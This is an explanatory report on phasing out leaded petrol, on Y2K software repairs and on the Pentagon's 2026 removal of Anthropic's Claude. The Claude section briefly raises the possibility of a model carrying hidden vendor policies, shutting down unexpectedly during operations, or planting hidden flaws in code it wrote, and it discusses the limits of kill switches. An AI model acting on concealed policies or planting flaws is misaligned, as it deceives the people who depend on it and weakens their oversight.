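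The warning therefore held for a minority of hard-working engines but not for most cars. The EPA kept a little lead in petrol while it investigated, and tests showed that lead-free additives could reduce the wear. The 1996 ban on leaded petrol for road use exempted farm machinery, boats, racing cars and aircraft. *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (EPA, 1996) reports that leaded fuel made up only 0.6% of petrol sales by then, and that all but one of the refiners still making it in 1995 had since stopped. Farmers could still legally use leaded petrol, but they might not find anyone selling it.

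### What replaced lead

Refiners made up most of the lost octane by changing how they processed petrol. About 40% came from isomerisation, which rearranges straight molecules into branched ones that resist knocking. Other refinery processes supplied nearly 30%, and additives, including methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), supplied the remaining third.

Like some CFC substitutes, MTBE caused a new problem. It dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly underground, so it spread from leaking fuel tanks into wells. Even a few dozen parts per billion can make water taste and smell of solvent. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half its drinking water. California banned MTBE from 2004, and most refiners elsewhere in the United States stopped using it in 2006, mostly switching to ethanol.

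Lead removal was only partly to blame for the harm from leaks of MTBE, an additive that replaced lead. MTBE use grew much further in the 1990s, when Congress required petrol in the smoggiest cities to contain more oxygen, which MTBE supplies. MTBE was also far less harmful than lead. But storage tanks had leaked before anyone added MTBE to petrol, and regulators who studied only exhaust fumes could easily miss what a leak would do.

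Some refiners outside the United States used MMT, a manganese compound. Breathing large amounts of manganese can damage the nervous system, and the EDF (1996), an American environmental group, asked refiners not to use MMT until further health tests were complete. Refining processes that raise octane can also increase the amount of benzene in petrol, and benzene causes cancer. Catalytic converters destroy much of the benzene, so the risk was greater in countries that removed lead before most cars had converters.

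### The last countries to stop

In 2002, six years after the American ban, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to *The Fuels Campaign* by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP helped to run a new partnership of governments, companies and campaign groups to end the use of leaded petrol. The partnership gave 86 countries technical advice, and its purposes included investment in refinery upgrades, according to the think tank IISD. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006.

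Countries that imported their petrol could order unleaded from the same suppliers, but those with old state-owned refineries had to pay for new equipment or start importing. This probably helps explain why some oil producers were among the last to switch. Corruption also caused delay. In 2010 Innospec, a manufacturer of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales.

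Algeria announced in June 2021 that it would stop selling leaded petrol. The state oil company planned to keep selling it until the end of the year, but stocks ran out in July, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. The worldwide phase-out for cars took 48 years, counting from the first American limits.

### Why small aircraft still use it

Airliners burn unleaded jet fuel, but most small aircraft with piston engines use a leaded petrol called 100LL. LL stands for "low lead", but a gallon can contain about 2.1 grams of lead, nearly as much as car petrol did in 1970. The United States has fewer than 200,000 of these aircraft, and they burn roughly a thousandth as much fuel as its road vehicles. Yet they now account for up to 70% of the lead the country releases into the air, because it has removed so many other sources.

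The small market is one obstacle. The market for car petrol was big enough to justify large investments in refineries, but few companies can expect to recover the cost of developing a fuel for so few customers. Many small airports also have only one tank for aviation petrol, so if they switch to a fuel that suits two-thirds of the aircraft, they must either buy another tank or turn customers away.

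Safety rules also make leaded fuel harder to remove from aviation. A regulator approves each model of aircraft and engine for particular fuels, and the owner needs a new approval to use a different one. An engine failure that would be a nuisance on a motorway can kill people during take-off. Aircraft engines also run for long periods at high power, which worsens valve-seat wear, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted when it planned an early comparison of unleaded car petrol with 100LL. Cars switched to unleaded petrol mostly as owners bought new ones, but this would take too long with aircraft, which owners keep for decades. Approval rules could also make an AI model inside a medical device hard to replace, since another model might need new tests in every type of device that uses it.

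Trials have shown why regulators are careful. In June 2023 the University of North Dakota, which runs one of the country's largest flight schools, moved its fleet to UL94, an unleaded fuel with lower octane. By October its mechanics had found unusual valve-seat wear, and the school went back to leaded fuel. The engine manufacturer later suggested that the fuel's composition, as well as its lack of lead, might have contributed to the wear.

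Another fuel, G100UL, has enough octane for high-performance engines, and in 2022 the FAA approved it for essentially all piston aircraft. After it went on sale in California, some owners blamed it for peeling paint and leaking fuel tanks. Its developer, GAMI, disputed this and pointed to the age and condition of the aircraft. Swift Fuels, which developed a rival fuel called 100R, has told pilots not to mix the two, which matters to those who refuel at different airports.

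Local governments have found it hard to move faster. Santa Clara County, California, stopped selling leaded fuel at its two airports in 2022, after a study found more lead in the blood of children living near one of them. Pilots objected that many aircraft had no approved alternative. In 2024 Congress required airports that sold 100LL to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until nearly all piston aircraft could use an unleaded fuel that met an industry standard. Airports can still add another fuel. Boulder, for example, began selling UL94 ahead of Colorado's own 2030 phase-out (Ryan, 2026, *Boulder Adds UL94 Under Transition Plan*).

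The 2030 target still stood in late 2026, but without a full timetable. In July, the FAA's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). The final transition plan, released days later, kept the date but did not settle the detailed schedules for the national and Alaskan phases (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). Many decisions must wait for more tests and a second plan (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*).

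Approvals are moving faster than the plan. In July the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to its approval of 100R (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*), and in October European regulators recognised the existing American approvals for more aircraft. But the number of approved models can overstate progress, because the 30% or so of aircraft that need high-octane fuel burn about 70% of the total, by a common industry estimate. In July, Swift was still preparing to test 100R in seven higher-compression engines (Ryan, 2026, *Swift Plans Seven-Engine 100R Testing at FAA Technical Center*). Until engines like these can use an unleaded fuel, most of the lead will remain even if most aircraft have switched.

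## The year 2000 date problem in software

In the late 1990s, organisations around the world had to correct software that stored years as two digits, usually while still using it. American federal agencies expected to spend about $8.4 billion on the work, and two weeks before the date change they reported that 99.9% of their most important systems were ready. Few serious failures followed. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

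### How two digits went wrong

Early programmers left out the "19" because computer storage was expensive. To work out someone's age, a program subtracted the last two digits of the birth year from the last two digits of the current year. For a woman born in January 1935, this gives:

- at the end of 1999: 99 − 35 = 64
- at the end of 2000: 00 − 35 = −35

In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits would subtract 35 from 00 and calculate the age of a woman born in 1935 as -35 instead of 65. One program might reject her pension claim because an age cannot be negative. Another might drop the minus sign, treat her as 35 and refuse the pension without showing an error, and a third might crash. The White House Office of Management and Budget warned of all three kinds of failure in *Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000* (1997).

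Sorting would go wrong too. In a first-come, first-served queue, a claim from January 2000 ("00") would jump ahead of one from December 1999 ("99"). Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

### A deadline nobody could move

Organisations dealt with the year 2000 problem by repairing software in place, and no government could postpone the deadline of 1 January 2000. By contrast, regulators gave telephone companies more time to remove Huawei equipment when that work ran late. Nearly every organisation also needed programmers at the same time, and had to test its changes while the old systems kept running.

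The fixed date helped because everyone could know it years ahead, and a tester could set a spare computer's clock forward to see what would happen. The Social Security Administration, which pays American state pensions, began working on the problem in 1989, though most agencies began much later.

Some systems would fail before 2000. A program that handled five-year loans, for example, first processed a "00" date in 1995. Organisations therefore had to work out when each system would first need a date after 1999.

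### The five phases

Congress's audit office set out a method for federal agencies in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997). It has five phases:

1. Awareness: senior managers learn what a failure could do to the organisation, appoint someone to run the project and involve every department.
2. Assessment: staff list the systems, work out what depends on each one, and decide which to repair, replace or retire.
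3. Renovation: programmers make the changes. They also write "bridges", which convert dates that pass between repaired systems and those still using the old format.
4. Validation: testers check each program alone, then with related programs, then as part of the whole system, and finally with real data.
5. Implementation: staff put the repaired systems into daily use, sometimes running the old and new versions side by side to reduce the risk.

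GAO expected testing to take more than a year and possibly over half the budget. A programmer might correct one date quickly, but the correction could break another program that still used two-digit years. Formal testing generally finds only 80–90% of errors, so agencies needed time to find the rest while using the software.

The US General Accounting Office wanted federal agencies to finish their repairs by mid-1998, but the Office of Management and Budget's first schedule let them keep programming until December of that year. Many agencies were already late. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest had finished their assessments, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost.

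While repairing their systems, agencies also planned for failures. A second GAO guide divided this planning into four steps: initiation, business impact analysis, contingency planning and testing (IT Law Wiki, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*). Each agency ranked its critical functions, described a fallback for each one, and specified what would trigger it. Agencies also wrote "day one" plans for the New Year weekend, covering staffing and data backups. Some chose to shut down their servers before midnight and restart them afterwards.

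The US Department of Energy had to use its contingency plan at Oak Ridge, a nuclear site in Tennessee. After midnight, part of the system that tracks nuclear material began labelling files with four-digit years, but the program that transferred the files expected two. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until programmers fixed the fault.

An organisation could use the same five phases to remove an AI model. In an emergency shutdown, however, it would lose the model before starting the assessment.

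### Finding systems that nobody had listed

John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems beforehand, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Many private firms also found that their inventories were wrong or missing. British departments found that they kept poor track of software staff had installed without permission, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). Once they had inventories, some departments found systems they could do without. One customs region cut its local administrative systems by almost 60% with no loss of effectiveness.

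GAO wanted each inventory to record every system's purpose, owner, and programming language, along with the other systems it exchanged data with. Such an inventory was much closer to a dependency map than the rural carriers' lists of Huawei equipment were. The Pentagon went further and traced the path that information took through each of its main missions. It then tested all the systems on that path together to catch any minor system that a vital one relied on.

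Embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, heating controls and hospital monitors, were harder to find. An owner might not know that a device contained one or that the chip kept track of the date. Often the only way to find out was to ask the manufacturer. The US Food and Drug Administration helped set up a website listing which medical devices were safe, and it received about 317,000 inquiries in 18 months.

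In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Out of a million chips, that is 10 failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Organisations only learned that the early forecast was far too high by testing many chips.

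Companies also depended on their suppliers' computers. Many suppliers would not discuss their progress because they feared customers would sue if a statement turned out to be wrong. In October 1998 Congress limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith, and telephone and electricity companies began to share more of what they had learned. An organisation listing its uses of AI could meet the same reluctance when it asks suppliers which models their products contain.

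### Deciding what to repair first

Agencies did not have the time or staff to repair everything, so GAO told them to sort their systems into three groups. They had to convert or replace "mission-critical" systems, those an agency needed to do its main job. Systems for important supporting work came next, and marginal ones could wait until after 2000. For example, a benefits agency would repair its payment system before its room-booking system.

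In 1997 federal agencies counted 8,562 mission-critical systems, according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997). They planned to repair 62%, replace 13% and retire 5%. Another 19% were ready. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) reports that 6,167 of 6,175 mission-critical systems were ready by mid-December 1999. The eight unfinished systems belonged to the Defense and Justice departments and mainly did administrative work.

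The number of critical systems had fallen by 2,387, and planned retirements explain only about 430 of these. Agencies probably merged many of the others or decided that they were not critical, so the 99.9% success rate does not apply to the original list. But agencies had also finished work on over 97% of their less important systems, so they cannot have hidden many failures by moving systems off the critical list.

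British departments had more than 300,000 critical systems to check. The Ministry of Defence alone found over 30,000 vulnerable systems, of which it considered about 1,700 critical. It reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. The project cost the ministry about £150 million and employed 1,350 people at its peak.

### Four digits or a pivot year

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, but this changed the layout of the data. Suppose a customer's record contains a name, a date and then a bank balance. Two more digits in the date push the balance two places along, so programmers have to change every program that reads the record. They also have to convert old files and agree on the new format with anyone who receives the data.

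A quicker repair, called windowing, left the stored data alone and made the program guess the century. The programmer chose a pivot year. With a pivot of 20, the program reads:

- 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019
- 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999

For a driving licence issued in 1998 that expires in 2003, an unrepaired program calculates the length as 03 − 98 = −95 years. A windowed program correctly calculates 2003 − 1998 = 5. But if the licence runs from 2018 to 2023, the windowed program reads the expiry year as 1923 and makes the same error as the unrepaired one, because 1923 − 2018 = −95.

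A later pivot postpones the failure, but a window can cover only 100 years. With a pivot of 50, the program would work until the end of 2049 but would read a pensioner's birth year of 1935 as 2035. A pension office and a bank might therefore choose different pivots and misread the dates they sent each other. The Senate committee warned of both problems in February 2000. Programmers could also move the pivot forward from time to time, as Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* explains, but someone had to remember to do it.

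An estimated 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing, according to a New Scientist report that O'Gara (2020) quotes. The report also quotes the media scholar Dylan Mulvin, who called windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it only postponed the problem. That seems too harsh, because an organisation with a year left might not have had time to expand every date, and it could reasonably expect to replace many of its programs before 2020. But it needed to record where it had used windowing and when each window would end.

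Some organisations evidently did not do this. In January 2020 the programmer Jef Poskanzer described systems that treated 2020 as 1920, according to Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?*. In Poland a clock fault stopped thousands of Novitus cash registers from printing receipts, according to *The pull of the present* (2020).

Some date failures that month did not come from leftover repairs. New York's parking meters stopped taking credit cards, but the city said the payment software was "configured to end" on that date, which sounds more like an expiry date than a window. The wrestling video game WWE 2K20 also stopped working at midnight, but it had come out only a few months earlier, so its fault was probably new.

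### Old programs and the people who understood them

Many of the affected business systems were written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. By the 1990s most new programmers were learning other languages, and many of the people who had built the old systems had retired. The government's systems were often 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented, so a programmer might have to read thousands of lines of code to find the dates.

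Some organisations had lost the source code for some of their programs. Programmers write source code, and another program translates it into instructions that a computer can run. Without the source code, an organisation could still run the old program but could not easily change it. GAO told agencies to identify these "non-repairable items" during the assessment, because replacing a program usually takes much longer than correcting its dates.

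The federal government rehired some of its retired employees for year 2000 work and waived its usual rule of reducing their salary or military pension. Agencies could also pay programmers 10% extra to stay, or up to 25% with special approval. The Treasury said that staffing had been a major problem, especially at the tax service, and that these incentives had largely solved it. Many American and European companies hired Indian software firms, which had plenty of programmers and charged less.

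Software tools that found and corrected dates automatically also helped. OMB later said these tools had removed the concern about a shortage of technicians. That may overstate their effect, since some agencies had reported trouble hiring and keeping experts in 1998. But the tools probably help explain why the shortage did less damage than people had feared.

The retirees were useful because they had worked on these systems or similar ones before they left. An organisation that waits too long may find that nobody with that experience is available. Research on skill loss also suggests that people can lose abilities even while they stay in the job.

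### What it cost

In February 1997 federal agencies expected to spend $2.3 billion fixing the date problem. By December 1999 they expected to spend $8.38 billion, about 3.6 times as much. Outside experts had said the first figure was too low. Washington Technology (1997) reported that the research firm Gartner put the federal cost at $30 billion. Capers Jones, who ran a software research company, gave a similar figure to Government Executive (1997) and said of the agencies, "I don't think they have a clue how much software they have." He was right that they had underestimated the cost, but his own figure was too high, at more than three times the December 1999 estimate.

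The comparison is inexact because OMB's total leaves out upgrades that agencies would have bought anyway. It also leaves out the federal share of repairs to state systems that run federal programmes.

Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, which let agencies pay for problems they discovered late. The rural telephone companies, by contrast, waited 33 months for full funding to replace their Huawei equipment.

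The figures for whole countries are much weaker:

| Estimate by | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | – |
| IDC, a research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | $300–600 billion |

The Irish Times' *Few symptoms of doom but it's too early for the all-clear* gives Gartner's worldwide figure and explains that IDC's total includes $40 billion for repairs after the date change. The Senate committee also mentions a Newsweek journalist's figure of $500 billion.

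There was no agreed method for adding up the costs. One common rule was to allow a dollar for every line of code, but few organisations knew how many lines they had. Companies also used the deadline as a reason to replace old computers early, and an estimate can include all, some or none of that spending. The world spent hundreds of billions of dollars, but the figures are too imprecise to establish whether the total was $300 billion or $600 billion.

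### What failed

Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the Pentagon lost the ability to process data from one of its satellite intelligence systems. The fault was in a ground station computer, not the satellite. Backup procedures met the most urgent needs, and the station was fully working again on 3 January. The Pentagon had run dozens of large-scale tests before the date change, so even careful preparation did not catch everything.

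American air traffic control had several faults, but the aviation regulator said none affected safety. At eight sites, a system that warns of dangerous winds stopped for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. On 29 February, a Louisiana system for checking whether patients qualified for public health insurance failed for about ten hours because it did not accept the date.

Other failures came from outside the organisations that had done the repairs. By mid-February, 872 doctors' offices and other senders had submitted at least 50,475 claims to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, with treatment dates in 1900 or 2099. Medicare's contractors sent the claims back. Most had come from providers that had not upgraded their systems.

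The most harmful known failure was in Britain. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield used pregnant women's ages to help estimate their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January to May 2000 its computer got the ages wrong, and more than 150 women received incorrect results. Four women had babies with Down's syndrome after the laboratory told them their risk was low. The error lasted for months because the results looked plausible.

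There were certainly more failures than anyone recorded. Companies had no reason to publicise theirs. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

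### Was the effort wasted?

The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), calls most of the spending on the year 2000 problem "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". Russia, Italy and Spain spent less per person than the United States but did not suffer the disasters that many forecasters had predicted for countries that fell behind. Quiggin also points out, in *Y2K*, that 1999 passed without serious incidents, although Gartner had expected about 30% of failures to happen before 2000. On this view, most organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems in advance and corrected other faults as they appeared, an approach called "fix on failure".

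Koskinen defended the repairs in an interview recorded in the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), arguing that they had prevented massive disruption. In another defense of the repairs, the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This is a good explanation for poor countries but a weaker one for Italy, which had modern banks and telephone networks.

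The Senate committee thought countries that started late had done more than outsiders realised, much of it in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies had repaired the systems in their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to prepare. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem, and others had extra staff ready to do the work by hand.

These answers partly support Quiggin. If a country could prepare adequately in a few months, the United States probably did not need to spend so much. But the latecomers used software tools and lessons from those who had started earlier, so not everyone could have waited.

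The scarcity of reported failures in 1999 is also ambiguous, since companies had as little reason to publicise failures then as they did after the date change. GAO had told agencies to rank systems partly by when they were likely to fail, so programmers may have repaired many of the systems likely to fail first in time.

Fix on failure works well when a fault is obvious and easy to undo. The makers of WWE 2K20 released a fix within a day, and a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with the right date. It would have been a bad policy in Sheffield, because nobody knew there was anything to fix. It would also have been risky for a tax or pension system, where a repair might take months and thousands of other organisations might need the same programmers.

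Repairing large, old systems in advance was probably worth the money, since testers could set the clock forward and watch them fail. Much of the checking of embedded chips and simple office equipment probably was not, at least in hindsight. The cost estimates do not separate the two kinds of work, so nobody can say how much of the total was wasted.

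## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, Anthropic's large language model, from its systems, and took just over seven. Models from rival companies took over the work, so the Pentagon was changing vendors, as rural American carriers did when they replaced Huawei's radios. But nobody outside the department can easily check that Claude is gone, because there is no equipment on a tower to inspect.

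### The dispute and the rulings

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions.

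The department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important tool, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use, "and not operational decision-making". He had also told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

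On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. The government later limited this ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

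The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, which have had opposite results so far. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, and that the designation broke the first law.

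On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

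On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

None of these rulings stopped the removal. The California judge had temporarily blocked the government's orders on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

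### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, according to WDEZ, and at the time of the dispute it was still the only large language model on them. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, three times as long as Trump allowed for phasing Claude out.

Among other uses, Claude sorted and analysed intelligence for the military in the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. People had built prompts (written instructions to the model) and workflows around Claude. The military also used Claude to support its operations against Iran, and continued to do so after the ban.

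Changing models in a system like this can require rewriting and retesting prompts as well as connecting the new model. Suppose an analyst prompts Claude to read a hundred field reports and list every vehicle and its location in a table, which another program plots on a map. A different model might put the locations in another format or leave out vehicles whose position is vague. The map would have gaps, and someone would have to rewrite the prompt and test the whole sequence again.

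*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable the company had become and that they could lose access. The department had evidently let people build on Claude without first working out what would happen if it had to do without it.

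The Pentagon also depended on Claude through its contractors. Some sold it products that called Claude while running, and others had used Claude to help make their products. A military office could therefore rely on Claude without knowing it or having a contract with Anthropic.

### Civilian agencies cut access first

Many civilian agencies moved to cut off Claude well before the six months were up. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced it was suspending all Anthropic models on the AI service it provides to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks.

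Agencies could cut access quickly because that only stopped the model, but they still had to find out what had relied on it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March, three days after the order, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It began mapping its dependencies only after deciding to cut access. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, so for a time Claude was removed there without a substitute.

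Other agencies moved more cautiously. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March until it received further guidance. The California court found that some of the agencies Anthropic sued had taken only interim measures or no relevant action.

The agencies that acted within hours probably used Claude mostly as an assistant that staff opened when they needed it. Losing such an assistant is inconvenient, but staff can return to their old tools the same day. Pentagon staff were using Claude in a war, and Amodei said he did not want them "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

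### Moving the military's work

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban, according to Scientific American. But on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The department was trying to install several models instead of one.

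A new model has to pass security tests before anyone can use it for real work. When Anthropic supplied a new version of Claude, the cloud companies and the department each tested it. Evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its answers with answers from people and other models. Presumably OpenAI's and xAI's models went through something similar.

The department had some practice at removing a model. Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way companies patch ordinary software, so each new version replaces the old one completely. Every upgrade had therefore been a small removal, though the new model came from the same company and probably behaved more like the old one than a rival's would.

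A model that passes these tests may still work poorly in an established workflow. Scientific American pointed out that heavy users with customised workflows had the most to lose, and that a new model makes new kinds of mistakes. An analyst who has learned to double-check Claude's dates may keep checking dates unnecessarily and miss the new model's errors in place names. Experienced users therefore need to try a replacement on tasks whose answers they already know, then rebuild their workflows and retrain their colleagues around its weaknesses.

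Michael had expected little disruption because the department was already adopting other AI systems, according to MeriTalk. By September he considered the change a success. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

This is weak evidence that the replacements did the job better. Michael was in charge of the change and was reporting other people's opinions. Those people may also have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older version of Claude, since the department had little reason to approve new Claude models while it was removing Claude.

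Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems. But this official mostly blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work, which could not connect to other software or read email. The official also could not build AI agents on it, though in July a department task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to do so. Changing the model would not have fixed these problems.

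There is no good figure for what the change cost the department. Contractors bore some of the expense, and their trade associations told the California court that members had to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the restrictions took effect.

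### The missed deadline

The Pentagon set three successive deadlines:

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | six months | 27 August |
| First memo from the chief information officer, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, used almost identical wording in both memos, according to Breaking Defense. In the April version, she left out the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". She issued that version a week after the California judge blocked the designation, and the ruling probably explains both the omission and the new date.

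Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own memo, less than a page long, seven weeks after the April memo. On 9 July its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice to find and report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the September deadline from this notice had 54 days, although the department as a whole had allowed 180.

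Contractors also had a reason to delay removing Claude. If Anthropic won in court, a judge might make the department and its suppliers undo much of the work, so a company that removed Claude promptly risked paying to remove it and then to restore it.

Michael said in late August that the department had deleted "over 90%" of Anthropic's software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. On 10 September he told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. If both figures measured the same thing, the department had made no visible progress in about two weeks.

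The two figures may have measured different things. According to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), the August figure covered software in all the department's systems, while the September figure covered its classified AI workload. Michael did not explain how he counted either. A share of workload can also make a removal look more complete than it is, as BT's traffic figure did. The last tenth of the Pentagon's workload may have included the workflows that were hardest to rebuild.

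The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes the delay in removing Claude to the number of systems that contained it. It puts the delay at about two months, but the BBC's report came less than six weeks after Hegseth's deadline. The Pentagon missed its last deadline by only a few days.

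Seven months is fast compared with the rural carriers' swap, but the Pentagon had no towers to rebuild and mainly had to approve, connect and test software. The delay is notable because replacements were on sale from the first day and the department could order its own staff to switch.

### Who could check that Claude was gone?

Accounts conflict on when Maven, the best-known system involved, stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven days before the Pentagon stopped using it.

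Both accounts could be partly right. Palantir might have moved Maven's main functions off Claude in the spring while some units kept workflows they had built themselves, or it might have kept Claude as a fallback. Michael might also have been wrong, or the BBC's sources might have seen an unused connection. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Maven runs on classified networks.

Anthropic could not settle the question either. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the California court, the company hands its model to the department or a main contractor and cannot see the military's prompts. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. A safeguard in the military version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can see a customer's requests fall to zero, but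 Anthropic could not see this on classified networks.

In an emergency, the same lack of access would prevent Anthropic from obeying an order under the AI Kill Switch Act to stop copies of Claude inside classified networks. The government would have to find and stop them itself.

The two courts disagreed about how much risk remained if Anthropic could not access its models. The California judge found nothing in the record showing how the company could disable Claude during an operation. The department argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own policies into a model before delivering it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

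Contractors reported on themselves through an online form. Even an honest contractor could easily give a wrong answer, because a tool it had bought might call Claude through a chain of three suppliers. Inspectors could visit the rural carriers' sites, but an inspector looking for Claude would have to search software and records of model requests, often on networks that require a security clearance.

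It was also unclear what counted as removal. If a programmer used Claude to write part of a logistics program in 2025, the program can run without Claude, and removing that code would mean rewriting software that works. The trade associations complained that they had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. For a dispute over a supplier, it is probably enough to stop using the model. If the worry were that a dangerous model had hidden flaws in the code it wrote, inspectors would also have to find that code, and few companies would have recorded which lines came from an AI model.

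Meanwhile, other parts of the government were adopting Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it in April for cybersecurity work. It is hard to say whether the department had removed all of Anthropic's products by October without knowing whether it had stopped using Mythos.

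The department's cloud suppliers could search their servers for installed copies of Claude and check whether any program still sent requests to those copies. But they would be checking their customer's work, and they would miss uses outside their servers. A check by people with the necessary clearances who had no part in the removal, such as the department's inspector general or Congress's audit office, would be more convincing.

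### Rival models made the removal possible

Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He said the leading AI company changes so often that the military could be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. Having several approved suppliers would also have made the removal quicker, because the department could have moved work to models that had already passed its tests.

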